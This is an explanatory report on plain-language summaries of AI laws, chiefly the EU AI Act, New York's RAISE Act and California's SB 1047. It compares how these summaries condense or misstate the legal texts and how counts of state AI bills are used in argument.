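# Plain-language summaries of AI legislation for policymakers and journalists

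## What these summaries are and why they are used

A plain-language summary of a law is a short account of it in ordinary words, with no legal force. Parliaments, campaign groups, law firms and news outlets all write them. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are often summarized this way because they are long and technical, and many of the people who vote on them, enforce them or report on them are not lawyers.

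The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, shows how long AI legislation can be. *The AI Act Explorer*, a free online edition from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists 113 articles, 13 annexes and 180 recitals in the version adopted in 2024. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* or the Digital Omnibus on AI, brought the total to 119 articles and 14 annexes, according to the independent online edition *Explore the EU AI Act*. An official preparing for a meeting or a reporter on deadline may have only minutes to find out what the Act requires. Jones (2024), who posted the institute's own summary of the Act, promised readers everything they need to know in ten minutes.

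### Bills, statutes and their parts

A bill is a proposed law that can still change. A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted, and only the enacted text is binding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act as a bill in April 2021. It became a statute in 2024, after the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it.

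Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes both the Commission's 2021 proposal and the final text. The proposal would have banned four kinds of practice. The final text banned eight, adding untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, emotion recognition at work and in schools, crime prediction based solely on profiling, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation. A journalist relying on a summary of the 2021 proposal would therefore have missed four of the eight bans.

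Drafts from the last months before adoption cause smaller problems. *Summary* (Villegas Bravo, 2024), written for the American privacy group EPIC, relied on a draft that a journalist had leaked in January 2024, as no official final text was public yet, and warned readers of this. *A Series on the EU AI Act* (Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan, 2024), written for CDT Europe, the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, came out on the day in March 2024 when Parliament approved the Act. Some of its article numbers come from earlier drafts. For example, it places the duties of organisations that use AI in Article 29, but the enacted text has them in Article 26. Article 29 now covers applications from the bodies that certify AI systems.

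The statute's articles impose the duties, and its annexes hold lists and technical detail on which the articles depend. Article 6, for example, makes a system high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, so readers need the annex to tell whether software that sorts job applications faces the Act's heavier duties. The annexes are therefore more important than *The AI Act Explorer* suggests when it describes them as supplementary information. The recitals, numbered paragraphs before Article 1, give the legislature's reasons. They do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. A summary has even less legal weight than a recital, so a company that breaches an article by following a mistaken summary is still in breach.

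### The AI Act in outline

The Act sets duties for AI according to risk. It bans nine practices, by the European Commission's current count, including social scoring and apps that generate fake nude images of real people. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, logging, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk because of the product it is part of, such as a surgical robot, or because of its use, such as marking exams or examining visa applications. Transparency duties are lighter. People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. General-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have their own rules, with more for the most capable. The Act adds no rules for other AI, which makes up most of the AI now in use. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model,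 or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The deployer, a person or body that uses an AI system professionally, has fewer. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models since August 2025, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

### Who writes the summaries, and for whom

A summary's priorities depend a good deal on what its writer wants from the reader. Madiega's 13-page briefing gives members and staff of the European Parliament background for their work, and several of its pages cover the positions of industry, consumer groups and academics. The Parliament updates such briefings at key stages of a law's passage, and this one is a fourth edition. The Commission's web page has a wider audience, including the companies that must comply with the Act. The Commission proposed the Act and helps enforce it, so it is hardly neutral,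 and its page introduces the Act as a step towards European leadership in AI.

Even official summaries can contain errors. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and adds duties, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Madiega gives this threshold in operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed, but the legal test is the total number of operations, however long the training lasts. Madiega also says that providers must assess, in some cases, how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights. Article 27 gives that duty to deployers, chiefly public bodies and private ones that provide public services. Villegas Bravo makes the same mistake, while Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan assign the duty correctly. A city council that relied on Madiega or Villegas Bravo would expect its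 software supplier to carry out an assessment that the law requires of the council.

Campaign and research groups usually want the reader to care about a particular issue. Of their summaries, the Future of Life Institute's *High-level summary of the AI Act* (2024) has the broadest intended readership, because the institute chose the parts most likely to be relevant to any reader. Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, describes the institute as an independent non-profit that works to reduce large-scale, extreme risks from technology, partly through policy engagement. The institute is listed in the EU's transparency register, the public list of organisations that seek to influence EU policy, and presents its AI Act website as a source of objective information. CDT Europe's explainer is the first of a series on human rights, and in it Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan doubt whether "prohibition" is the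 right word for some of the bans, because the exceptions are so broad. AlgorithmWatch wrote *A guide to the AI Act, the EU's new AI rulebook* (2022, updated 2025) for the general public, and opens it with the judgement that the Act does not protect fundamental rights in a meaningful way.

One rule shows how differently the same provision can come across. A system whose use appears in Annex III escapes the high-risk class if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. (Systems that profile people cannot escape this way.)

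- Madiega presents the rule as a filter that Parliament asked for.
- AlgorithmWatch attributes it to heavy industry lobbying, and warns that developers can use it to avoid most of the Act's requirements.
- Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan stress that the provider need only document its judgement and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Villegas Bravo mentions a further duty, which the 2024 text did contain and the other three leave out: the provider must still register the system with the EU.

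Any of these summaries would give readers a fair idea of the mechanism, but their sense of whether it is a scandal would differ quite a bit depending on which one they read.

Law firms write summaries for companies that may need legal advice. Clifford Chance's *The EU AI Act* (2024) is dated 12 July 2024, the day the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal, and advises businesses to raise awareness and set up a realistic implementation plan. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) was published three days after the amending law and lists the firm's relevant practice areas at the top of the page. Publishing this quickly helps readers and presumably also advertises the firms.

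News outlets want to hold readers' attention, and *I read the EU's AI Act so you don't have to*, from the technology site TechRadar, offers in its title to save them from reading the law. It overstates the Act's reach by telling organisations in the EU that they would need to make changes if they use AI in any capacity. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems fall in the class for which the Act introduces no rules. The closest the Act came to a universal duty was Article 4, which at first required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The 2026 amendment softened that requirement.

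### How widely people use them

Evidence of use is thin, and most of it comes from the publishers. The Future of Life Institute reports that its AI Act website has more than 150,000 users a month. This figure covers the whole site, which also includes the full text of the law, a tool for checking which duties apply to a company, and about two dozen guides and articles. The institute gives no separate figure for the summary and does not explain how it counts users. It also reports over 40,000 subscribers to its newsletter, which it calls the go-to resource for EU policymakers, but does not break down who they are. The notice with the subscriber number still refers to the "proposed" AI Act, so the number may be out of date.

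Reuse by others is easier to check. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, included the Future of Life Institute's summary in a series of audio versions of its course readings. The 18-minute recording, from May 2024, is good evidence that the summary was a course reading then, but does not show that it still is. A polytechnic in Bragança, Portugal, hosts a copy of the summary on one of its websites. Madiega's briefing for Parliament links to a different explainer on the institute's site, about the codes of practice for general-purpose models. This link is minor evidence, but it is the only direct evidence here that the site has reached someone who writes for legislators. It is not known how many officials or reporters have read the summary itself.

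### Why people might want them

Research on legal language partly explains why these summaries are used. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) analysed about 10 million words of text and found that contracts contain far more rare jargon, passive verbs and centre-embedded clauses than ordinary English. A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause. In "A deployer who uses a system that ranks job applicants must inform them", the reader has to remember "a deployer" until reaching "must inform". Two shorter sentences avoid this: "Some deployers use systems that rank job applicants. They must inform the applicants." In two experiments with 184 participants, people understood and remembered less of contract excerpts with these features than of excerpts without them, and centre-embedding reduced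 recall the most.

The researchers later gave the same task to 105 American lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports the results beside those for non-lawyers:

| Readers | Recall of the legal version | Recall of the plain-English version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | about 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | about 45% | over 50% |

Non-lawyers who read the contracts in plain English did at least as well as lawyers who read the originals. The gain is modest, since non-lawyers still forgot half or more of what they had read in the plain version. A second group of over 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as better in quality and just as enforceable.

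These experiments used contracts. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) studied statutes in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*. They compared the United States Code, the compilation of federal laws in force, with six other kinds of English, from academic writing to television scripts, and found several times more centre-embedded clauses in the laws than in any of the others. To find out why, they asked 80 people without special training to write a law against a crime, in the role of a lawmaker, and to describe such a law to foreign visitors, in the role of a tour guide. The same people wrote more convoluted sentences as lawmakers. A separate experiment with 200 people found no evidence that convoluted sentences come from adding conditions to an existing draft. Martínez and colleagues conclude that people write this way because it makes a text sound like law. The tour guide's job is close to that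 of someone who writes a plain-language summary, and taking on that role seems to be enough to make the prose simpler.

It is well established that American contracts and federal laws are hard to read. The AI Act is probably hard to read for the same reasons, but these studies did not test it, and EU drafters have their own habits and publish in 24 languages. The studies also did not measure how much time or expert help legislators and their staff have. It is plausible that they have too little to work through 113 articles, and the European Parliament employs researchers to brief them, but neither point shows that people open summaries because they lack time. Some may only want to find the right article, or need something short to quote.

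The experiments tested contracts rewritten in plain English with their content intact, whereas a ten-minute summary of the AI Act also drops most of the content. Martínez and colleagues argue that drafters could simplify laws without losing or distorting what the laws communicate. If they are right, plain wording need not lose meaning, and any loss in a summary is more likely to come from what its writer cut.

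## How the Future of Life Institute's summary condenses the AI Act

Jones posted the *High-level summary of the AI Act* on 27 February 2024, about two weeks before the European Parliament approved the law. The Future of Life Institute revised the summary on 30 May to match Parliament's corrigendum, a corrected text with the final numbering. BlueDot's recording of the summary must follow the earlier version, because the recording's headings place the bans in "Title II", which the enacted law calls Chapter II.

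Two copies of the revised summary circulate outside the institute's site. One is the copy of the web page in Bragança. The other is a six-page PDF headed *AI Act* on a University of Trieste course website, and its wording differs in places. The institute still offers the summary on its own site as a ten-minute read. It updated a neighbouring page on 31 August 2026 and may well have corrected the summary too, so a fault in the copies is evidence only about the May 2024 version.

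### From 113 articles to six pages

The summary opens with four points, about 300 words in total, on the levels of risk, providers, deployers and general-purpose models. A reader who stops there has a roughly correct outline of the law.

The next step was selection. The institute kept the bans, the test for high-risk systems, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, the main duties of providers, the rules on general-purpose models, and the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. It left out a good deal that officials and reporters might want:

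- The headings jump from Chapter III to Chapter V. Chapter IV, on transparency, gets one line in the opening, without an article number, so a reporter writing about deepfakes has no pointer to Article 50.
- There is nothing on fines, or on a person's right to an explanation when a high-risk system has contributed to a decision about them. The institute mentions that companies building on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, but not that anyone can complain to a national authority under Article 85.
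- Deployers learn only that they have "some obligations". The European Commission spells these out in its own plain-language account: deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, put a suitable person in charge of oversight, and in many cases inform workers or the people affected.
- Providers do not learn that they must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it, or that they must register it.

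The gap in the summary's coverage of deployers probably matters most for public officials, because a ministry or city council is far more likely to use an AI system than to develop one. The summary avoids Madiega and Villegas Bravo's mistake about fundamental rights impact assessments only because it omits the general duty in Article 27 and mentions these assessments solely for police use of live facial recognition.

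The institute also regrouped the duties by who bears them. Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set requirements for high-risk systems, Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them, and Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system. The summary condenses these articles into eight lines under "High risk AI providers must", with one line each for Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17. This is an improvement for newcomers, who can see at once who has to act.

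The summary condenses each of eight duties to one line, and one of these lines is garbled. According to the summary, a system must record events relevant to "national level risks". Article 12 of the Act refers to systems that present a risk within the meaning of Article 79, which sets out how national authorities deal with such systems. "National level" describes that procedure, but applying the phrase to the risks makes an ordinary logging duty sound like a matter of national security.

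According to the web version, the summary links to the legal text where relevant, and the PDF gives article numbers for most of its content. Copying easily corrupts these numbers. In Bragança, a lost dash has turned "Art. 8-17" into "Art. 817". The Future of Life Institute also directs readers to its AI Act Explorer, which includes AI-generated summaries of individual articles from the Digital Policy Alert project. Anyone checking a summary there should make sure they are reading the article itself.

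### A passage that works

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model four duties. In the Act they take up a few hundred words and depend on two annexes. The Future of Life Institute reduces them to four lines, which come to this:

1. Write technical documentation covering how the provider trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluation.
2. Give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to comply with the Act.
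3. Have a policy for respecting copyright law.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The next paragraph correctly adds that providers of free and open-licence models have only the last two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The Institute's summary omits the requirements that providers keep the documentation up to date and show the technical part to the authorities on request. It also omits the requirement that the published summary of training content follow a template from the AI Office. It mentions only the Copyright Directive, although the copyright policy must cover all EU copyright law. A company's lawyer would need these details, but an official or reporter who read only the four lines would still understand correctly who must do what.

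Article 53 is fairly easy to condense because it is already a list and its duties apply to everyone in one group. The summary does worse with rules whose scope depends on a phrase in the middle of a sentence.

### Six lines beside the law

The table shows six lines from the May 2024 version of the summary next to the provisions they describe, as enacted in 2024. All but the fifth line, which is only in the PDF, are in the web version.

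| Summary, May 2024 | The law | What a reader might believe |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are "always considered high-risk" if they profile individuals | Art. 6(3): this applies only to systems listed in Annex III | An online shop's product recommendations are high-risk |
| High-risk uses include "researching and interpreting facts and applying the law to concrete facts" | Annex III, point 8(a): the system must be for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf, or for similar use in alternative dispute resolution | A law firm's research software is high-risk |
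| Police may use live facial recognition only when not using it "would cause considerable harm" | Art. 5(2): police must take into account the harm that would follow from not using it | Considerable harm is a separate legal test that police must pass |
| Models "present systemic risks when" their training passes the threshold | Art. 51(2): the law presumes that such models have high-impact capabilities | Passing the threshold settles the matter |
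| The threshold is 10²⁵ operations "per second" | Art. 51(2): the threshold is a total number of operations | The test is how fast the computer runs |
| "Minimal risk is unregulated" | Art. 4: all providers and deployers must see to their staff's AI literacy | A company that uses only a spam filter has no duties under the Act |

The first two lines are the most likely to mislead readers, because they make the high-risk class look much larger than it is. Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess things like a person's health, interests or behaviour, and many ordinary websites do it. In the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, profiling only prevents a system listed in Annex III from being exempted from the high-risk class. The institute's line comes just after the exceptions for Annex III, so a careful reader might guess that it applies only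 to those systems, but a reporter who quoted it by itself would misstate the law.

The summary's line on legal research doesn't mention judges, although Annex III covers AI that helps courts decide cases. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples. A system that drafts judgments for a judge is high-risk, but a tool that only searches a database by keyword or area of law is not, even when a court uses it. Software that a law firm uses to prepare its own arguments falls outside point 8(a), though the summary would lead the firm to think otherwise.

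The summary makes the Act's limits on police use of facial recognition look stricter in one way and looser in others. Article 5(2) requires police to weigh the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm that would result from not using it, together with the consequences for everyone's rights and freedoms. The summary makes that harm a precondition. The practical difference may be small, since the permitted purposes are grave, such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack, and harm is seldom in doubt. But the summary also omits the requirement in Article 5(1) that the use be strictly necessary for one of those purposes. It uses "e.g." and "etc." when listing the crimes that can justify a search for suspects, although the Act has a closed list of 16. It also does not mention that police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing them.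 The European Commission's account includes all three limits in a few lines.

The PDF is slightly closer to the Act. It describes the threat that can justify live recognition as "specific, substantial and imminent" and includes threats to physical safety, as the Act does. The web version omits "specific" and mentions only threats to life. The PDF also refers to "harm" rather than "considerable harm", but still treats it as a condition.

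The fourth line is the mildest of the six. The institute goes on to explain that a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission may designate other models on its own initiative, so anyone who reads the whole paragraph will understand that the threshold is not final. Still, the verb "presume" would have prevented the problem. The European Commission's *Article 51* uses it in a short summary above the legal text, marked as not legally binding, where models above the threshold "are presumed to have high impact capabilities", and this wording is no longer than the institute's.

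Madiega made the same mistake of giving the threshold in operations per second. The legal threshold is a total, which a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would pass after about 116 days. If it were a speed, reaching it would take ten million such machines running at once, and the rules on systemic risk would apply to no model. A technical reader would probably notice the error, because the sentence in the PDF also refers to a "cumulative amount of compute", but a reporter copying the figure might not.

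The sixth line is close to the Commission's own description of most AI systems. Neither accounts for Article 4, whose literacy duty, softened in 2026, applied to deployers of spam filters as well as medical devices. The duty was light, so the summary could fairly have called systems like spam filters nearly unregulated *by the Act*. The Commission's wording is better than "unregulated" on its own because it adds that existing legislation still applies. For example, a video game with AI in it remains subject to data protection and consumer law.

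Most of these faults have little to do with plain wording. The institute dropped a limiting phrase from each of the first two lines, and turned a factor and a presumption into firm rules in the third and fourth. A few words in each case would restore the legal meaning. Research on legal language suggests that cutting does more damage than simplifying. These examples fit that, but they are only six lines from one document, chosen by someone looking for faults.

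### The four levels of risk

The summary opens with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The first two correspond to Articles 5 and 6 of the Act, but the Act has no limited-risk class. Article 50 sets transparency duties for certain kinds of system and content, whatever their overall level of risk.

The summary also lists deepfakes under "limited risk", which could lead a reader to conclude that EU lawmakers thought them fairly harmless. The European Commission now calls this level "transparency risk", a better name because it describes the duty rather than the degree of danger.

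A bigger problem is that the levels look separate, when one system can belong in several. The law firm Pillsbury notes that transparency requirements apply to certain uses whether or not they are high-risk. Another firm, Slaughter and May, warns that a single product may trigger the rules on general-purpose models, high-risk systems, transparency and literacy. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, and applicants must also know that they are talking to a machine. An employer who read only the summary's "high risk" entry could miss the transparency requirement. Emotion recognition is even harder to place in one level. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, treats it as high-risk elsewhere, and requires deployers to tell the people exposed to it.

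General-purpose models do not fit on the scale either, since the four levels mostly concern what a system is for, and these models have no single purpose. The institute sensibly gives them a separate point in its opening. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan avoid the problem by dividing the Act into four ways of regulating: bans, duties for high-risk systems, duties for general-purpose models, and measures for dealing with risky systems at national level. But their list leaves out the transparency duties. The institute does not always use four levels. Its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, a page about its campaign on the law, has three categories of risk: unacceptable, high and low.

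The four levels are still a reasonable place to start. The Act does impose heavier duties where the danger is greater, and the Council of the EU shows the public a pyramid with four levels. Most newcomers first want to know whether the law bans a system, regulates it heavily or mostly leaves it alone, and the levels let them find out quickly. For the many organisations whose AI does nothing more sensitive than filter spam, that answer is nearly complete. Anyone whose system might be high-risk or need a label should check it against every level, even after finding one that applies.

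### Whether the institute's views show

The Future of Life Institute took part in the debate over the AI Act while the EU was writing it. It published an open letter from AI researchers before the Commission's draft came out, and a position paper in August 2021 on how to improve the Act. Its campaign page also includes an October 2022 civil society letter on general-purpose AI systems. According to its *About us* page, a director of policy leads its advocacy, and the institute works closely with leading AI developers when it prepares its positions. Because the institute presents the site as objective, readers may fairly ask whether its advocacy or its work with developers affected the summary.

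The summary's wording shows little sign of the institute's own views. Unlike AlgorithmWatch's guide, most of the summary lists duties without calling them too weak or too strong. The clearest exception is a footnote about police use of live facial recognition, which the Act lets either a court or an independent administrative authority approve. Citing Hacker (2024), the footnote warns that administrative authorities may be under greater political influence than judicial ones. This comment on the law would be better placed outside a summary, but the institute kept it to a footnote and gave a source, and it has no obvious connection with the extreme risks that are the institute's main concern.

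The errors in the lines on profiling, legal research and the systemic-risk presumption make the Act look stricter than it is. The error in the line on minimal risk makes it look more lenient, as does the threshold per second if taken literally. An organisation trying to exaggerate or play down the law would presumably have erred more consistently in one direction.

General-purpose models take up six of the Act's 113 articles, but together with the codes of practice and the AI Office they fill most of the last two pages of the summary's six-page PDF. The governance part covers only the supervision of these models and leaves out the national authorities that supervise most high-risk systems. This emphasis could reflect the institute's interests or the news in early 2024, and the text doesn't show which. At that time, the rules for general-purpose models were among the newest in the Act and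 were due to apply a year before most of the high-risk rules. Either way, a reader would overestimate how much of the Act is about models like those behind ChatGPT.

The Future of Life Institute's site is titled "EU Artificial Intelligence Act" and has an address ending in .eu, so a hurried visitor could easily take it for an official site. The institute states on its AI Act Explorer page that the resource is its own and is "not associated with the European Union". The running text of the *AI Act* PDF has no such statement and does not name the institute, so a student who downloads it may not realise that it comes from an organisation that campaigned on the law, and may not allow for that organisation's interests.

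## Summaries and counts of US state AI bills

US state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills at once. The bills may change from one week to the next, and most never pass. By 20 March 2026, lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced more than 800 that year, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), citing the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). On average, fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject become law, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. A reporter who summarizes a new bill is therefore probably describing something that will never take effect, and if the bill does pass, amendments may have made the summary inaccurate.

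### Digests, memos and trackers

The table shows the summaries that a reporter or legislator is most likely to use.

| Source | Who writes it | Version it describes | Contents | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Legislative Counsel's Digest | Lawyers who work for the legislature | The version it is attached to | Existing law, then what the bill would change | Not law, but courts sometimes consult it to work out what legislators meant |
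| Colorado's bill summary | Nonpartisan legislative staff | On the printed bill, the version first introduced; later versions online | The main provisions | Not law |
| New York's sponsor's memo | The member who introduces the bill, or their staff | Usually the version first introduced, unless the sponsor revises it | Purpose, provisions and reasons to support the bill | Not law, but courts sometimes consult it |
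| Bill trackers | Associations, think tanks, law firms and consultancies | The latest version their staff have read | Status and a short summary | None |

California's digest is the safest of these summaries to rely on, because the lawyers revise it when the bill changes. Colorado's printed summary carries a warning that it does not reflect later amendments, but people can easily leave that out when they copy the text.

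New York also publishes official bill summaries online, but they can be very thin. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* describes the RAISE Act, a bill on the most powerful AI models, in one sentence. It mentions the training and use of "frontier models" and adds that the bill "defines terms; establishes remedies for violations". Readers need the memo or the bill itself to learn who would have to do what.

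A sponsor's memo is partly advocacy, since the sponsor wants the bill to pass, and it can become outdated as the bill changes. When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he released a memo listing four requirements for AI developers: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, don't fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The third-party review and the employee protection were dropped before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

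Trackers of state AI bills differ in scope. NCSL, which serves state legislators and their staff, covers AI bills broadly. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, concentrates on AI governance. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, focuses on bills that could affect companies. The law firm Steptoe also has a tracker.

Their entries are usually short. MultiState's entry on California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, is two sentences long. It covers the requirements that large developers publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. It omits the duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and the protection for whistleblowers, both of which MultiState mentions in its article on New York. Readers can use such an entry to decide whether a bill deserves attention, but they need more detail to report what it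 requires.

### The RAISE Act in three versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original text on 19 December, after legislators had agreed to replace most of it. In this process, which New York calls a chapter amendment, legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes. Hochul signed that bill on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

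The table compares the New York State Senate's original text, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its amendment, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed June 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 | Amended 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such training | Same | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million |
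| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Same | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Same | $1 million, then $3 million, for developers with revenue over $500 million only |
| Start date | 90th day after becoming law | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the 2025 text and gives its fines correctly, but the maximum fines are now a tenth of those amounts. The guide also lists the attorney general and the state's homeland security division as the recipients of developers' incident reports, which now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

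Readers of an early summary would also misjudge which companies the Act affects most. Under the original text, a start-up with little revenue that had spent $150 million training one frontier model had every duty in the Act and faced the full fines. Now it must publish a transparency report for each new model and report incidents, but only larger companies can be fined for failing to do so.

The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline but narrowed what developers have to report. Under the 2025 text, they had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Under the amended text, they have to report such a theft only if it results in death or injury. A summary that updated only the fines would leave out this change. The amendment also removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk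 of critical harm. The law firm Willkie (2025) had correctly listed that ban while the bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

Some summaries were already out of date when they were published. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reported that a qualified third party would have to review developers' safety plans, although the text the legislature passed had no such requirement.

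The law was particularly awkward to summarize in the three months between Hochul's two signatures. The sponsor's press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presented the agreed changes as the contents of "the new law", with fines of $3 million for repeat violations, but the text Hochul had just signed set the maximum at $30 million. The release also called the $3 million an increase, which is true relative to California's $1 million cap, but it is 90% less than the maximum New York's legislature had passed.

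The law firm Alston & Bird gave 19 March 2026 as the start date, which was correct for the text as originally signed. Hochul did not sign the amendment until 27 March, so the original duties seem to have formally applied for eight days.

Other lawyers handled the problem better, giving readers a good chance of noticing that there were two sets of terms. A&O Shearman told readers that its summary used the signed text and the governor's announcement, and promised to update it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* warned that the agreed revisions were not yet in the enacted text. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted the governor's message about the changes.

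### The dispute over California's SB 1047

Summaries in New York went wrong mainly because the text changed, but in California in 2024, people also disagreed about what the same text meant. SB 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to guard against catastrophes, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing over $500 million in damage. Shortly before Governor Gavin Newsom decided whether to sign the bill, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) identified four aspects of it that opponents had misdescribed.

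One of those opponents, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), had already defended its position in a letter of 2 August to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI companies. The letter quotes the bill as it stood before the final amendments, so it and the Brookings article partly describe different versions.

The bill asked developers for "reasonable assurance" and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Critics had wrongly claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz quoted the bill's statement about certainty and complained more narrowly that the bill gave no other guidance on what reasonable assurance meant. Legislators later replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that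 courts have applied for centuries. Brookings thinks the critics' misdescription probably contributed to the change.

The start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill required developers to certify statements about risk under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something known to be false. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but argued that executives would still have to make judgement calls about uncertain risks and that fear of prosecution would discourage development. Brookings acknowledged a related worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. The final version replaced the criminal penalty with civil liability.

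The critics had a better case on the shutdown requirement. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that this would kill open-source AI, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. Wiener replied that the requirement covered only models within the developer's control, but his summary was more reassuring than the bill itself. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill applied this limit only to *derivatives* of a covered model, such as copies. Brookings calls the wording ambiguous, and the final amendments added the limit for covered models.

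The most widespread claim was that the bill would directly regulate start-ups and academics. In its final form it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune (adapt an existing model by training it further). Andreessen Horowitz objected that the August text covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which Brookings considers a misreading of the bill's definition of "developer". The definition of a covered model that the firm quoted set no dollar figure for fine-tuning, but it did set a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the firm could name only three existing models likely to exceed it. The firm also argued that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. As evidence that start-ups would pass the $100 million mark, it cited several that had raised more than that from investors, which is different from spending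 that much on training one model.

The claims about guaranteed safety and jail for honest mistakes misstated the bill's text, which anyone could have checked. Much of the rest of the dispute was about forecasts. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year and that developers would choose to work outside California. Brookings expected the bill mostly to clarify duties that developers already had under existing law. A careful summary could include these forecasts if it labeled them as forecasts.

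Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so the competing predictions about its effects were never tested. California enacted Wiener's narrower SB 53 the following year, and it took effect in January 2026. Summaries of SB 1047 are still easy to find online, but they don't describe what California now requires.

### How a count becomes an argument

A tracker's total is also a summary, reduced to a single number. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, a form of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. In May, Frazier and Thierer (2025) used the total in *1,000 AI Bills* to argue for preemption, noting that legislators were introducing almost eight AI bills a day. They acknowledged that some of these bills only set up studies or promoted the use of AI, but maintained that most state AI bills were meant to regulate it.

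By July, after Congress had dropped the moratorium, the count was appearing without its qualifications. The law firm Goodwin wrote in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) that the moratorium would have stopped "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills". The word "regulatory" changes the meaning, since a bill that funds university research on AI is AI-related but doesn't regulate anyone.

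Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. He estimated that about 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest placed no specific requirements on AI developers. That leaves around 60 bills in every thousand. About 80% of state bills fail, so at that rate perhaps a dozen of the 60 would become law. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 of the bills proposed each year mattered for the most advanced AI. His percentages are rough, but even if they were off by a lot, the number of relevant bills would be far below 1,000.

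Other counts of state AI legislation vary with what the counters include:

| Count | What it includes | Introduced | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, November 2025 | Anything AI-related, including study groups, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition | 1,136 | 136, of which 26 place duties on private developers or deployers |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | Bills that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI | 210 | 20, including some awaiting a governor's decision |
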